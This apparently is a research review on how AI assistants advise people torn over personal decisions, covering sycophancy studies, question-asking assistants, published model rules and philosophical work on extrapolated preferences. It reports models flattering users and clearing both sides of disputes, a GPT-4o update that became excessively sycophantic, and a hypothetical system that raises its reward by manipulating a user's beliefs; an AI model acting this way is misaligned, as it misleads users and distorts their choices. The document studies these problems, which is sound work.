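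The trial doesn't show what happens when an ambivalent person gets advice, because Luettgau and colleagues did not measure whether participants were torn. Someone who had already resolved to run twice a week could ask for a training plan, follow it and count among the 75.6%. Participants who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to do so, which fits the idea that many were already willing. A well-being score also doesn't measure whether someone is at peace with a particular decision. To study ambivalence, researchers could first measure how torn people were, then randomly assign which option the advice favors, and ask months later whether they would make the same choice again. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve this for a decision as serious as having a child, but researchers could use a smaller one, such as a choice between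 two evening classes.

The trial also covered only one conversation per person, and people may come to see an assistant differently the more they use it. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a model about relationships on five consecutive days. Their views of its competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. But the researchers set each day's topic, so many participants may have had no decision to make.

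### Agreeing with whoever is speaking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied it in personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). Across 11 models, they found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In an earlier version with the same title (2025), they tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of them on average.

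The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model over eight rounds. Participants whose model was set to affirm what they had done rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other participants did. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point lower. In a second experiment, 804 people read a single reply about an imagined conflict, and both differences were larger (2.0 and 1.5 points). The *Science* paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. According to The Decoder, neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI-generated removed the effect.

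This is better evidence about ambivalence than the UK trial offers, because the researchers deliberately asked for conflicts in which it was unclear who was at fault. Many participants presumably felt some wish to apologise and some wish to stand firm, and affirmation strengthened the wish to stand firm. The affirming model's replies also referred to the other person and their point of view less often. The effect of affirmation alone is harder to determine, because in the experiment with imagined conflicts, participants in the comparison group read that they were in the wrong, as the Reddit readers had judged. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

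Agreeing with a user isn't sycophantic if the user is right, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, gave models both sides of the same dispute. They took 1,591 posts in which Reddit readers had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. Models had to say only whether the writer was in the wrong. On average, they cleared both people in 48% of the disputes. In one dispute, a daughter refused to help her mother after her mother told her she knew nothing. GPT-4o cleared whichever of them was telling the story, while Gemini cleared only the daughter.

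A model can clear both sides without being inconsistent, because it sees only one version at a time, and each version contains what its narrator would choose to mention. Sometimes neither person is much to blame, but the required answer didn't allow for that. The 48% therefore probably includes some defensible answers, but they are unlikely to account for most of it, since human readers had taken a clear side every time.

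When a user is torn, the two narrators are the same person at different times. If a model agrees with the parent about the wine in the evening and then, the next morning, agrees about stopping, it has endorsed both sides without helping the parent choose. *ELEPHANT* does not test this, but researchers could easily adapt its method by asking people to describe their own dilemma once from each side and checking whether a model backs both.

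Newer models still do this. In April and May 2026, Klem and Peters ran the test with 1,000 disputes on four models (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, 2026). They tested each model through both its consumer app and the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. The table shows how often each model cleared both people.

| Model | Programming interface | Consumer app |
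|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four assistants are more agreeable in their apps than in the versions researchers usually test. Klem and Peters suggest that companies may add instructions to their apps that make the assistant warmer, but their data can't confirm this, and DeepSeek was less agreeable in its app. They also ran the models with step-by-step reasoning off or low where they could control it. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project, found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers. How a company sets up its assistant may therefore matter as much as which model it runs. These figures also date quickly, since OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model while Klem and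 Peters were collecting replies.

### An echo and a reflection

A counsellor's reflection can look like an echo because both draw on something the person has said. Suppose a parent writes about drinking wine, "It's the only hour of the day that's mine." An echo might be "You deserve that hour." A counsellor who had also heard about the parent's difficult mornings might say, "You need an hour to yourself, and you're not sure you want it to depend on wine."

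The second reply is a complex reflection, a guess at what the parent means, so the parent can correct it, perhaps by saying that the wine isn't the point and a bath would do just as well. The echo only approves, so the parent can't correct it without arguing against themselves. It also leaves out the mornings. The counsellor's version includes both sides, so the parent can take up either.

MI counsellors don't always reflect both sides. The counsellor in the weeknight conversation left out the appeal of the wine, but was working towards a target the parent had agreed to, and would have reflected the same side whatever the parent's mood. A model that echoes the user has no such target, so the side it reflects depends on the user's mood. It may also be unable to reflect both sides, because a user who opens a new chat at nine in the evening may not mention the mornings. It would then have to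 ask about them.

Good counselling would count as sycophantic on some measures. Three measures in *ELEPHANT* compare models' replies to general requests for advice with people's replies. Models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, compared with 60%. A skilled MI counsellor would also score high on the first two measures, because the method calls for empathy and holding back advice. Cheng and colleagues accept that whether such behaviour is appropriate depends on the context.

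The measure of direct guidance conflicts with *HumanAgencyBench*, which penalizes models for making the user's decision. Training a model to be more direct, in order to make it less sycophantic, could lead it to decide for people more often. The three measures also depend on an automated judge. Klem and Peters found that its agreement with each of two human annotators was only 0.19 to 0.34, where 0 is chance, although *ELEPHANT* had reported at least 0.65. The test with two sides of a dispute needs no judge and is closer to the torn user's problem, so its results deserve more weight.

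### What users' approval rewards

Deciding for users and echoing them may both result from how developers train assistants. Developers commonly ask people to choose between pairs of replies, and people usually choose within moments of reading them. The developers then train a preference model to predict these choices, and adjust the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly.

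Both failures can feel like help at the time. A clear instruction relieves someone who is tired of going back and forth, and agreement is pleasant to read. At nine in the evening, the parent might prefer "You deserve that hour" to a question about the mornings. Someone who has spent three years on the same decision might prefer "Have the child" to more questions. Neither person can know yet how they will feel about that answer next year.

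There is good evidence that people like being echoed. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated affirming replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers assigned the models at random, so differences between participants can't explain these results. *ELEPHANT* also reports that the human preference datasets developers use in training reward sycophantic replies.

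The evidence about deciding is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average, and they became more common in the same data between late 2024 and late 2025. But only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The rise could come from newer models, different people leaving ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal matters.

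They also tested a preference model. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the best. If eight of the 32 replies made the user's decision, a preference model that neither favoured nor penalised such replies would select one about a quarter of the time, the same as a random pick. If it favoured them, that share would rise as it had more replies to choose from, but the share stayed roughly flat. Training Claude with this preference model would therefore not make it much more inclined to decide for people, but would not correct the habit either. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so one trained only on users' ratings might do worse.

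Asking users later might give a better signal than ratings given at the time. Users rated conversations well below average when there were signs that they had come to regret an action or value judgement. This is partly circular, because the classifiers looked for signs of regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give a thumbs up. Still, it suggests that the same advice can earn a good rating on the day and a bad one once the person has acted on it. A developer could ask users a month later whether they would make the same choice again, as researchers on medical decisions do. That would miss people who never notice that anything went wrong. Users who had come to believe something false, and had sometimes acted on it, still rated the conversation above average.

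## Assistants that help users think without deciding for them

Users often reward agreement and clear instructions, so an assistant must be designed to leave decisions to them. Some researchers have built assistants that do little besides scaffolding, mainly by asking questions. The user describes a decision, the assistant asks about whatever they have left out or barely explained, and the user makes up their own mind.

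### How Reflecti-Mate chooses a question

Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, describe an assistant for people facing big personal decisions. Users start by writing down everything they think about the decision, without help. A small language model then splits the text into main thoughts and elaborations, which are reasons or details that support a main thought. It sorts the main thoughts into four categories:

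- **Internal** thoughts concern feelings and values.
- **External** thoughts concern facts, constraints and other people.
- **Experiential** thoughts draw on past experience.
- **Other** covers anything that doesn't fit.

Reflecti-Mate then measures depth and breadth. The depth of a thought is one plus its number of elaborations, Dᵢ = 1 + |Eᵢ|. The breadth of a category, Bₖ, is its number of main thoughts. The total attention a category has received, Sₖ, is the sum of the depths of those thoughts, which equals Bₖ plus the number of elaborations in the category. The category's average depth is Sₖ/Bₖ, or zero if the category is empty.

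Suppose the person undecided about having a child writes four main thoughts. They add two elaborations to "We'd need a bigger flat", one about rising rents and one about a lease that ends in spring. They add one to "I'd have to turn down the job abroad", explaining that the employer wants someone who can travel. They add none to "My partner would have to work longer hours" or "I'd like to bring someone up".

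| Category | Main thoughts (B) | Elaborations | Total attention (S) | Average depth (S/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Internal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Experiential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each turn, Reflecti-Mate either opens a neglected category or deepens an undeveloped thought. To open a category, it picks the one with the least attention, here the experiential one, and takes a question from a fixed list, such as what first-hand experiences the person has had that relate to having a child. To deepen a thought, it picks the least developed one in a category with a low average depth, here "I'd like to bring someone up", and the language model writes a follow-up question about it. The remark about the partner's hours is equally undeveloped, but its category is better developed, so Reflecti-Mate does not ask about it yet.

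The program chooses between the two at random, opening a category with probability ε and deepening a thought with probability 1 − ε. If ε were 0.3, it would ask about experience three times in ten. If the person replies that they once looked after their niece for a week and missed her afterwards, the experiential category has one thought and a total of 1, and the program recalculates before its next question. It also gives lower priority to thoughts that drew short answers earlier, and it tries not to jump between categories.

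These formulas count thoughts but don't measure how much each one matters to the person. The wish to bring someone up might matter more to this person than everything they wrote about the flat, and here the program happens to return to that wish because it is short. A thought can also be short because the person has nothing more to say about it.

Reflecti-Mate also doesn't record which option a thought favours, so someone could fill every category with reasons against having a child and still appear to have reflected broadly. In a decisional balance, an empty cell would show that one side was missing.

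### What 128 people wrote

Tarvirdians and colleagues recruited 128 adults who were making a major decision, such as whether to have a child, leave a job, end a relationship or move to another country. They randomly assigned half to Reflecti-Mate and half to a simpler agent. This agent used the same language model, with instructions to broaden and deepen the user's thinking one question at a time, but it kept no profile of the user's thoughts. Participants each answered at least ten questions and did not have to reach a decision.

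The researchers then counted words associated with reasoning, emotion and intuition. Compared with the other group, Reflecti-Mate's users wrote fewer reasoning words (by 0.51 standard deviations), more emotion words (by 0.35) and more intuition words (by 0.24). Among Reflecti-Mate's users, 72% agreed that the questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of the other group. The groups did not differ clearly on whether the questions had helped them elaborate (72% and 79%).

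Part of the difference in wording comes from the questions. Several of Reflecti-Mate's fixed questions ask about past experience, so any cooperative answer will contain past-tense verbs, which count towards intuition.

Tarvirdians and colleagues also found that the simpler agent made users' reflections more alike. They grouped people by the words in their unaided writing. Of these people, 73 used few reasoning, intuition or emotion words, 24 used many intuition words and 31 used many emotion words. After talking to the simpler agent, all three groups used more reasoning words, and their word use became similar. With Reflecti-Mate, the groups kept more of their original differences.

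The researchers planned this comparison only after collecting the data, and the 24 intuitive writers were split between the two agents. Some convergence would have happened anyway, because people picked for using many emotion words usually use fewer the next time. The intuitive writers' use of emotion words fell by about the same amount with both agents. The result for reasoning words is firmer. Their use rose in all three groups with the simpler agent and did not change significantly in any group with Reflecti-Mate.

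A general assistant with a well-written prompt works much like the simpler agent. If it keeps asking people to justify what they say, it may put motives that are hard to defend at a disadvantage, even if it favours neither option openly. Someone deciding whether to have a child, for example, can explain the cost of a bigger flat more easily than the wish for a child.

It is unclear how torn these participants were. When they rated the clarity of their decision beforehand, the median answer was 4 out of 5.

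### Talking compared with writing

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested whether written questions help people as much as an AI coach does. They asked 517 employed adults to each set three career goals for the coming month. One group talked for about 22 minutes with an AI coach running on Claude Sonnet, which asked about their background, what energised them and their priorities, and then helped them word their goals. Another group spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions on the same topics. A control group just typed in their goals.

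Two weeks later, the 323 people who had passed the attention checks and returned rated their progress from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.45 with the AI coach, 3.34 with written questions and 3.02 with no support. The coach group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than the group with no support, but only 0.08 higher than the written-questions group, which was not a significant difference. A rough 95% interval for that second difference, calculated from the group sizes, runs from −0.19 to 0.35, so the coach could be moderately better than writing or slightly worse. If the true advantage is 0.08, a trial would need about 2,450 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

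The coach and the questionnaire differed most clearly in felt accountability, meaning how far people felt answerable for their progress. It was 0.43 standard deviations higher with the coach. Schimpf and colleagues calculate that accountability explains the coach's effect on progress relative to writing, and they make this claim in their title. But the study found no clear effect on progress. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to feel accountable, so people who were keener from the start may have reported both more accountability and more progress.

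The trial also measured whether people were pursuing their goals because they wanted to or because they felt they should. The three groups did not differ, although the coach's users had much more specific goals (2.04 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.85 after written questions). Schimpf and colleagues suggest that there was little room for improvement because everyone had chosen their goals freely.

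Accountability is useful to someone who has already decided. The parent who plans to go without wine from Monday to Thursday might keep to it better if they expected a chatbot to ask about it on Friday. But accountability could put pressure on someone who is still undecided. Someone who tells a coach that they will "start trying for a baby by spring" may later go ahead partly because they said so, even though they still have doubts.

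### Recommending or extending the user's own reasoning

Some assistants ask for the user's reasoning and then comment on it. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. Their 21 participants, most of whom had investing experience, managed an imaginary portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. In one round, an assistant recommended funds to buy or sell. In another, participants wrote their plan and reasons, and the assistant added comments in the text that pointed out gaps but mostly avoided specific recommendations. After each round, participants saw how the portfolio had performed over the next two years.

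| | Recommending | Extending |
|---|---|---|
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said the assistant gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Average time taken | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

Recommendations made people more confident, but fewer of them were satisfied once they saw the outcome. The researchers ran no significance tests because they had so few participants, and satisfaction depended partly on price movements they had invented. Even so, the gap between confidence and satisfaction is a good reason not to judge an assistant by how sure people feel at the end of a chat.

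Eleven participants preferred the assistant that gave recommendations, and ten preferred the one that commented on their reasoning. Those who preferred recommendations wanted something they could act on. One participant who preferred comments had given the recommending assistant more freedom than usual and "thought about it even a bit less".

Comments were also most useful to people still forming a plan, while those who already had one tended to defend it. One participant admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". An assistant that builds on the user's reasoning can therefore reinforce what the user already thinks, even when its comments are critical, because the user reads selectively.

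The commenting assistant wasn't neutral either. Reicherts and colleagues had instructed it to look for poor diversification, which is a reasonable standard for a cautious investor, but nobody has a comparable standard for deciding whether to have a child. To point out gaps in the undecided person's reasoning, an assistant would need an idea of what complete reasoning looks like, and that idea could favour one answer.

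### Planning medical care in advance

The stakes are higher in advance care planning, in which people decide which life-sustaining treatments they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. After observing consultations at a hospital in Taiwan, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) built *PreCare*, a planning website with three AI assistants. One interviews users about their values. Another answers questions about treatments from a database that physicians have checked. The third goes through the consequences of each option, including quality of life, cost and the work for carers. Professionals who tested the site insisted that its information should not favour any choice.

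Twelve people aged 26 to 73 used the site both with and without the assistants. They wrote an average of 358 words with the assistants and 88 without them, and 11 of the 12 preferred the version with assistants overall. They also rated it higher for exploring their values, for completeness of knowledge and for confidence in their decisions.

One participant complained that the assistants' way of interacting made them feel hurried to answer, while the plain version left more time for "internal dialogue and reflection". Another felt stuck when they didn't know how to answer a follow-up question. In a separate usability test, some users found the process a little too long. One of them didn't use the skip buttons because it felt wrong not to reply after the site had answered.

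Only a few people made these remarks, but they point to a plausible weakness of chat. A worksheet can stay on the kitchen table for three days, as Franklin's sheet of paper did, while a chatbot's question seems to call for an answer now. Hsu and colleagues plan to add a progress bar, which would show users how much remains but could also encourage them to finish. A button for returning to the question tomorrow would address the complaint more directly.

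One participant lost confidence because the assistants made them realise how little they understood their options. The researchers treat this as a problem of empathy. The drop in confidence may also have been a good result, since someone who doesn't understand a treatment probably shouldn't feel sure about accepting or refusing it.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers of general assistants have adopted some of these ideas. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that when a user asks something like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give them an answer.

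Miller and Rollnick also describe MI as guiding, but OpenAI's procedure is closer to a decisional balance, because it has no target outcome and involves asking the user about both sides. This suits someone deciding whether to leave a partner, but it suits the parent less once they have asked for help cutting down, because the trials with drinkers give little reason to dwell on what they enjoy about wine.

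OpenAI made the break-up rule more formal in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version includes the example of a user who is no longer sure they like their boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him (OpenAI, 2025). In the approved reply, the assistant tells the user that only they can decide, and asks what felt different when things started to change. The reply marked as a violation begins, "Honestly? Yes." The example is in a section that neither users nor the developers of other apps can override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update of 18 August 2026 as dealing mainly with teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, so the relationship advice is probably unchanged.

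The Model Spec also forbids the assistant to steer users towards its own agenda, including by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". An MI summary that leaves out the client's reasons against change is selective, but it might still be allowed if the user had chosen the goal, since the agenda would then be the user's.

The document is less neutral about long-term goals. In one example, a user who is fed up with their job plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter. The user had earlier said that saving for a home and having a stable income were priorities. The approved reply reminds them of this and suggests other options before drafting anything.

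That reply raises a motive the user had left out, which an assistant needs to do when someone writes in a single mood. But it also delays the letter, which favors the earlier goal over the present one. The Model Spec limits this by telling the assistant to raise such concerns briefly and then respect the user's decision. An assistant could treat both motives more equally by writing the letter, mentioning the savings and suggesting that the user wait a day before sending it.

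The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on general principles. It tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, encourage independent thinking and avoid deliberately vague answers. It accepts reliance on Claude where the person would endorse it on reflection. That test is sensible for someone who wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. It is harder to apply to an ambivalent person such as the parent, who might endorse one kind of help in the morning and another at nine in the evening.

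Published rules are evidence of what a company intends, but models don't always follow them. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its models do not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy.

### When users want an answer

Users who ask for a view may find questions evasive. In the Reflecti-Mate study, ten participants either complained that the agent only asked questions or said they had expected advice. When people asked for its opinion, the agent told them it couldn't give one. That was honest, but people may soon tire of an assistant that answers every request for an opinion with another question.

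Withholding a view can also be less respectful than giving one. If an assistant's questions reveal its view anyway, users could argue more easily with a plain opinion. But an opinion given at the start may become the centre of the conversation, and most people in the UK trial followed the advice they received. Reicherts and colleagues' results suggest a compromise: the assistant asks for the user's reasoning while the user is still forming it, then gives its own view if the user wants it. Tarvirdians and colleagues similarly suggest letting users switch between questions and advice. Neither study tested such a combination.

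An assistant can also challenge users without telling them what to choose. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* recommends that, when the stakes are high, an AI ask whether the person is approaching the decision in the right way. They might need to involve other people, find out more or consider more options. For the person undecided about having a child, the most useful remark might be that they have discussed it five times with a chatbot but only once with their partner.

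### The burden of thinking

Answering questions takes effort, and people who are torn may already be exhausted. Participants in the investment study took twice as long when they had to write out their reasoning, and they rated the task as slightly more demanding. In the PreCare study, the participant who felt stuck preferred the version without assistants because it required less thinking.

Neither study included people in a crisis, but general assistants will meet them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) notes that people bring deeply personal decisions to ChatGPT and that some are in serious mental and emotional distress. Ten questions about values would be a poor response to someone who has just learned that their partner is leaving. That person may first need comfort, practical help or another person, and an assistant could ask whether anything has to be decided right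 away. Tarvirdians and colleagues call for more research and ethical review before anyone uses systems like theirs with vulnerable people.

### Steering through questions

An assistant that never states an opinion can still influence users by what it asks. In MI sessions, questions about change mostly brought out change talk, and there is no reason to think a chatbot's questions work differently.

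The approved reply in OpenAI's break-up example shows how easily this can happen. It asks the user to think back to when their feelings started to change. An MI counsellor who wanted the user to leave could have asked the same question, because the user will mostly remember what went wrong. They might also notice that the trouble began with a stressful job, which would favour staying, but the reply doesn't ask what they still like about their partner.

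Reflecti-Mate has a subtler version of the problem. Its questions refer to the decision by a label, which in the study's list of topics was "Have/adopt a child". With that label, the program would ask about the person's feelings and experiences about having a child, but not about a life without one. The fixed questions cover outside factors that support the decision and constraints that make it difficult, but they present remaining childless only as the absence of the other option.

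Information can also steer users' decisions. One PreCare user learned from the site's list of common questions that attempts to restart the heart fail more often than they succeed. The user decided to refuse all treatments, but would probably have accepted them all without that information. If the fact is accurate and relevant, the user was better informed and had no reason to complain. But physicians had chosen and ranked the questions, and a different order might have led some users to a different decision.

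Developers could test for this kind of steering by describing the same dilemma twice, once as "whether to have a child" and once as "whether to stay childless", and comparing the questions the assistant asks. If it asks mostly about children in the first version and mostly about freedom in the second, the wording is influencing its questions. The test wouldn't detect an assistant that favours the same option under both wordings, so developers would also have to count how often it follows up on reasons for each side.

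### Going round in circles

Reflection can turn into rumination, in which a person goes over the same worries without getting closer to a decision. The undecided person has been doing something like this for three years. An assistant that is always available and always has another question could make it worse. In one experiment, undecided people felt further from a decision after deliberating.

Reflecti-Mate has some protection against this, because each elaboration raises a thought's depth and makes the program less likely to return to it. If the user writes five sentences about their fear of regret, the next question will probably be about something else. But the formulas count every elaboration as progress, even if it repeats an old worry in new words. The conversation also ends only when the user stops it, and the program doesn't measure whether they are nearer to a decision.

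Near the end of a session, an assistant could ask what the person still needs to find out and when they want to return to the question. The person might decide to talk to their partner on Sunday and not discuss it with the assistant until then. If they came back with nothing new, the assistant could point this out. None of the studies tested whether this would help, and none measured rumination.

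### Regret, decision quality and later behaviour

The studies measured outcomes too early to show whether scaffolding leads to better decisions. Tarvirdians and colleagues ended their study before anyone had to decide, and acknowledge that assessing decisions would take longer studies. Hsu and colleagues asked people how confident they felt, but did not check whether their chosen treatments matched the values they had described, or whether they would make the same choices a month later. The investment study came closest to measuring regret, but it used an imaginary investor's money.

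Only the goal-setting trial measured later behaviour. It used participants' own ratings after two weeks and counted progress towards a goal as success, so anyone who had sensibly dropped a goal would have scored badly.

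## When an assistant may take a side

An assistant that only helps users think may let them make a mistake it could have prevented. The best argument for resolving someone's ambivalence is that they would settle it one way if they knew more and were closer to the person they wish to be. Pushing them in that direction would then give them what they want.

### What a better-informed self would choose

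Yudkowsky (2004) developed this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to specify what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, which is what he would ask for if he knew the facts. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him.

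A single fact settles Fred's case, but ambivalent people mostly know the facts already. Yudkowsky's further condition, that people be "more the people we wished we were", matters more for them. In a second example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, because it would horrify Fred once his hatred had faded.

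The parent who drinks every evening may be in a milder version of this position. They want the wine but also want to be someone who doesn't need it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea, adds that the extrapolated person would have better self-control, which fits the parent even more closely. If their wish to drink less is steady, an assistant that helps them keep to their plan at nine in the evening serves their volition.

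Yudkowsky also names three things that make a volition hard to work out. Spread means nobody can predict what the person would end up wanting. Muddle means the volition contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they had one but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The person undecided about having a child may have a muddled volition, because they might long for quiet if they had a child and for a child if they didn't. Their volition may also have spread, if a week with their niece would tip them toward having a child and a week in the job abroad would tip them against it. A wiser and kinder version of this person could still choose either life.

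When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open instead of guessing. He would also let it act more readily to prevent something people will regret than to bring about a particular outcome. He is stricter with ordinary helpers, who should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond what the friend would readily agree with. People, he argues, extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should treat that answer as final.

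He exempts a superintelligence from the rule for friends, partly because it might have a detailed model of Fred's mind. A chat assistant knows only what the user types, which is usually less than a friend knows, so the rule for friends suits it better. Under that rule, the assistant could remind the parent of the plan they made on Monday, but could not tell the undecided person that deep down they want a child.

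### Finding a preference or making one

A hidden volition would have to exist before anyone asks about it, but many psychologists think that people construct some of their preferences while answering. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. One fixed ranking can't produce both answers, so the way the researchers asked must have affected what people said.

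Suppose the undecided person cares equally about raising a child and about keeping their quiet life. Twenty minutes of questions about either one could sway their decision, and they could sincerely say the conversation helped them discover what they wanted. Their agreement afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the assistant found the right answer.

Researchers could test whether an assistant's questions reveal a preference or help create it by randomly varying which side the assistant asks about first. If people reach much the same decisions in either order, the questions are probably revealing a stable preference. If the order changes their decisions, the questions are partly creating the preference, and an assistant should be reluctant to act on it.

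A constructed preference can still be a good one. Someone who has never thought about having children has to form a view somehow, and a partner or a week with a niece will also influence it. An assistant's influence needs more scrutiny than a family member's because its developer may profit from the result, and because training can teach it to influence people without anyone intending this.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how that could happen. Developers usually train a system to maximise a fixed reward function that represents what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues instead write the reward as R_θ, where θ is the user's current state of mind, and let the system's actions change θ.

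In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100. That exposure also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more, so each later one scores +100. Three exposures therefore total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step (the sum of R_θₜ over time) will convert him whenever there are more than two steps.

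Judging everything by Bob's original preferences, R_θ₀, would protect him here, but the same rule can harm other users. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. It then encourages those thoughts, even if Charlie would have come to question them. The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often cannot act.

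They also point out that welcome influence can produce the same numbers. The parent's first week without wine might be miserable and the later weeks better, which is also an early loss followed by larger gains. The formula doesn't capture the difference between this case and Bob's, which is that the parent asked for the change.

### Today's user and next year's

A person can also give an assistant conflicting instructions at different times. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, treat such conflicts as a trade-off between a user's present and future selves. They suggest that an AI could deliberately make some choices less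 convenient, or use evidence and argument to support a change in behaviour if the user wants that.

Suppose the parent makes Alice's arrangement on Monday morning and asks for a wine recommendation on Tuesday at nine. The parent was calmer on Monday, but on Tuesday they know how bad the day has been. If the assistant always followed the latest instruction, nobody could use it to keep a resolution, but if it always followed the first, the parent could never change their mind.

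The parent and the assistant could agree on Monday what the assistant will do on Tuesday. It might mention the plan and suggest waiting half an hour, then answer the question if the parent still wants the wine. This would give the earlier choice extra weight, but the parent could cancel the arrangement on any morning.

An undecided person has given no earlier instruction for an assistant to follow. The assistant can't simply defer to their future self either, because who they become depends on the decision. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would dislike the life. An assistant that helped him pursue it would satisfy him now but disappoint him later.

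### Whether ambivalence needs a cure

The case for resolving ambivalence also assumes people are better off without it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gives the best-known defence of that assumption. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) observes that people can step back from their desires and approve or disapprove of them. In his view, having a desire doesn't give someone a reason to act, because they first have to decide whether to accept it as their own. People are wholehearted when they act on a desire, want that desire to move them, and have no conflict about it at any level. Frankfurt thinks this is as much freedom as anyone can have, and regards inner division as a serious threat to wellbeing.

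Frankfurt writes that the rejected desire may remain as intense as before, as long as the person is clear about which side they are on (quoted in Ventham and Coninx, *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*). The parent could therefore be wholehearted about alcohol-free weeknights and still badly want a glass at nine. An assistant that counted their remarks about wine might wrongly conclude that they were still torn.

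Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness doesn't entitle an assistant to supply the answer, since nobody can accept a desire on someone else's behalf. But it does little to rule out steering. He holds that a person's present attitude to a desire matters, not its cause, and that causes beyond their control could produce a unified will. He has indifferent causes in mind, rather than a company with something to sell. Taken literally, though, his view implies that a user whom an assistant had steered into wholeheartedly wanting a child would be as free as one who came to want a child alone. Wholeheartedness is therefore a poor measure of whether a conversation went well.

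Ventham and Coninx draw on two other philosophers, Patricia Marino and Justin Coates, who deny that ambivalence is a defect. Frankfurt likens a divided will to a self-contradictory belief. Coates replies that the comparison fails because two incompatible lives can both be worth wanting, whereas contradictory beliefs can't both be true. Ventham and Coninx give the example of Aoife, an academic who must move to Italy to advance her career but also wants to stay near her family and partner. If she felt no conflict, she would be overlooking something valuable. On Coates's view, she can take the job and still care just as much about what she left.

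Marino argues that "an internally divided self can be a fully rational and good self". She adds that a conflicted person has to reflect before acting, whereas an unconflicted one may be acting on impulse. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* goes further, claiming that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing.

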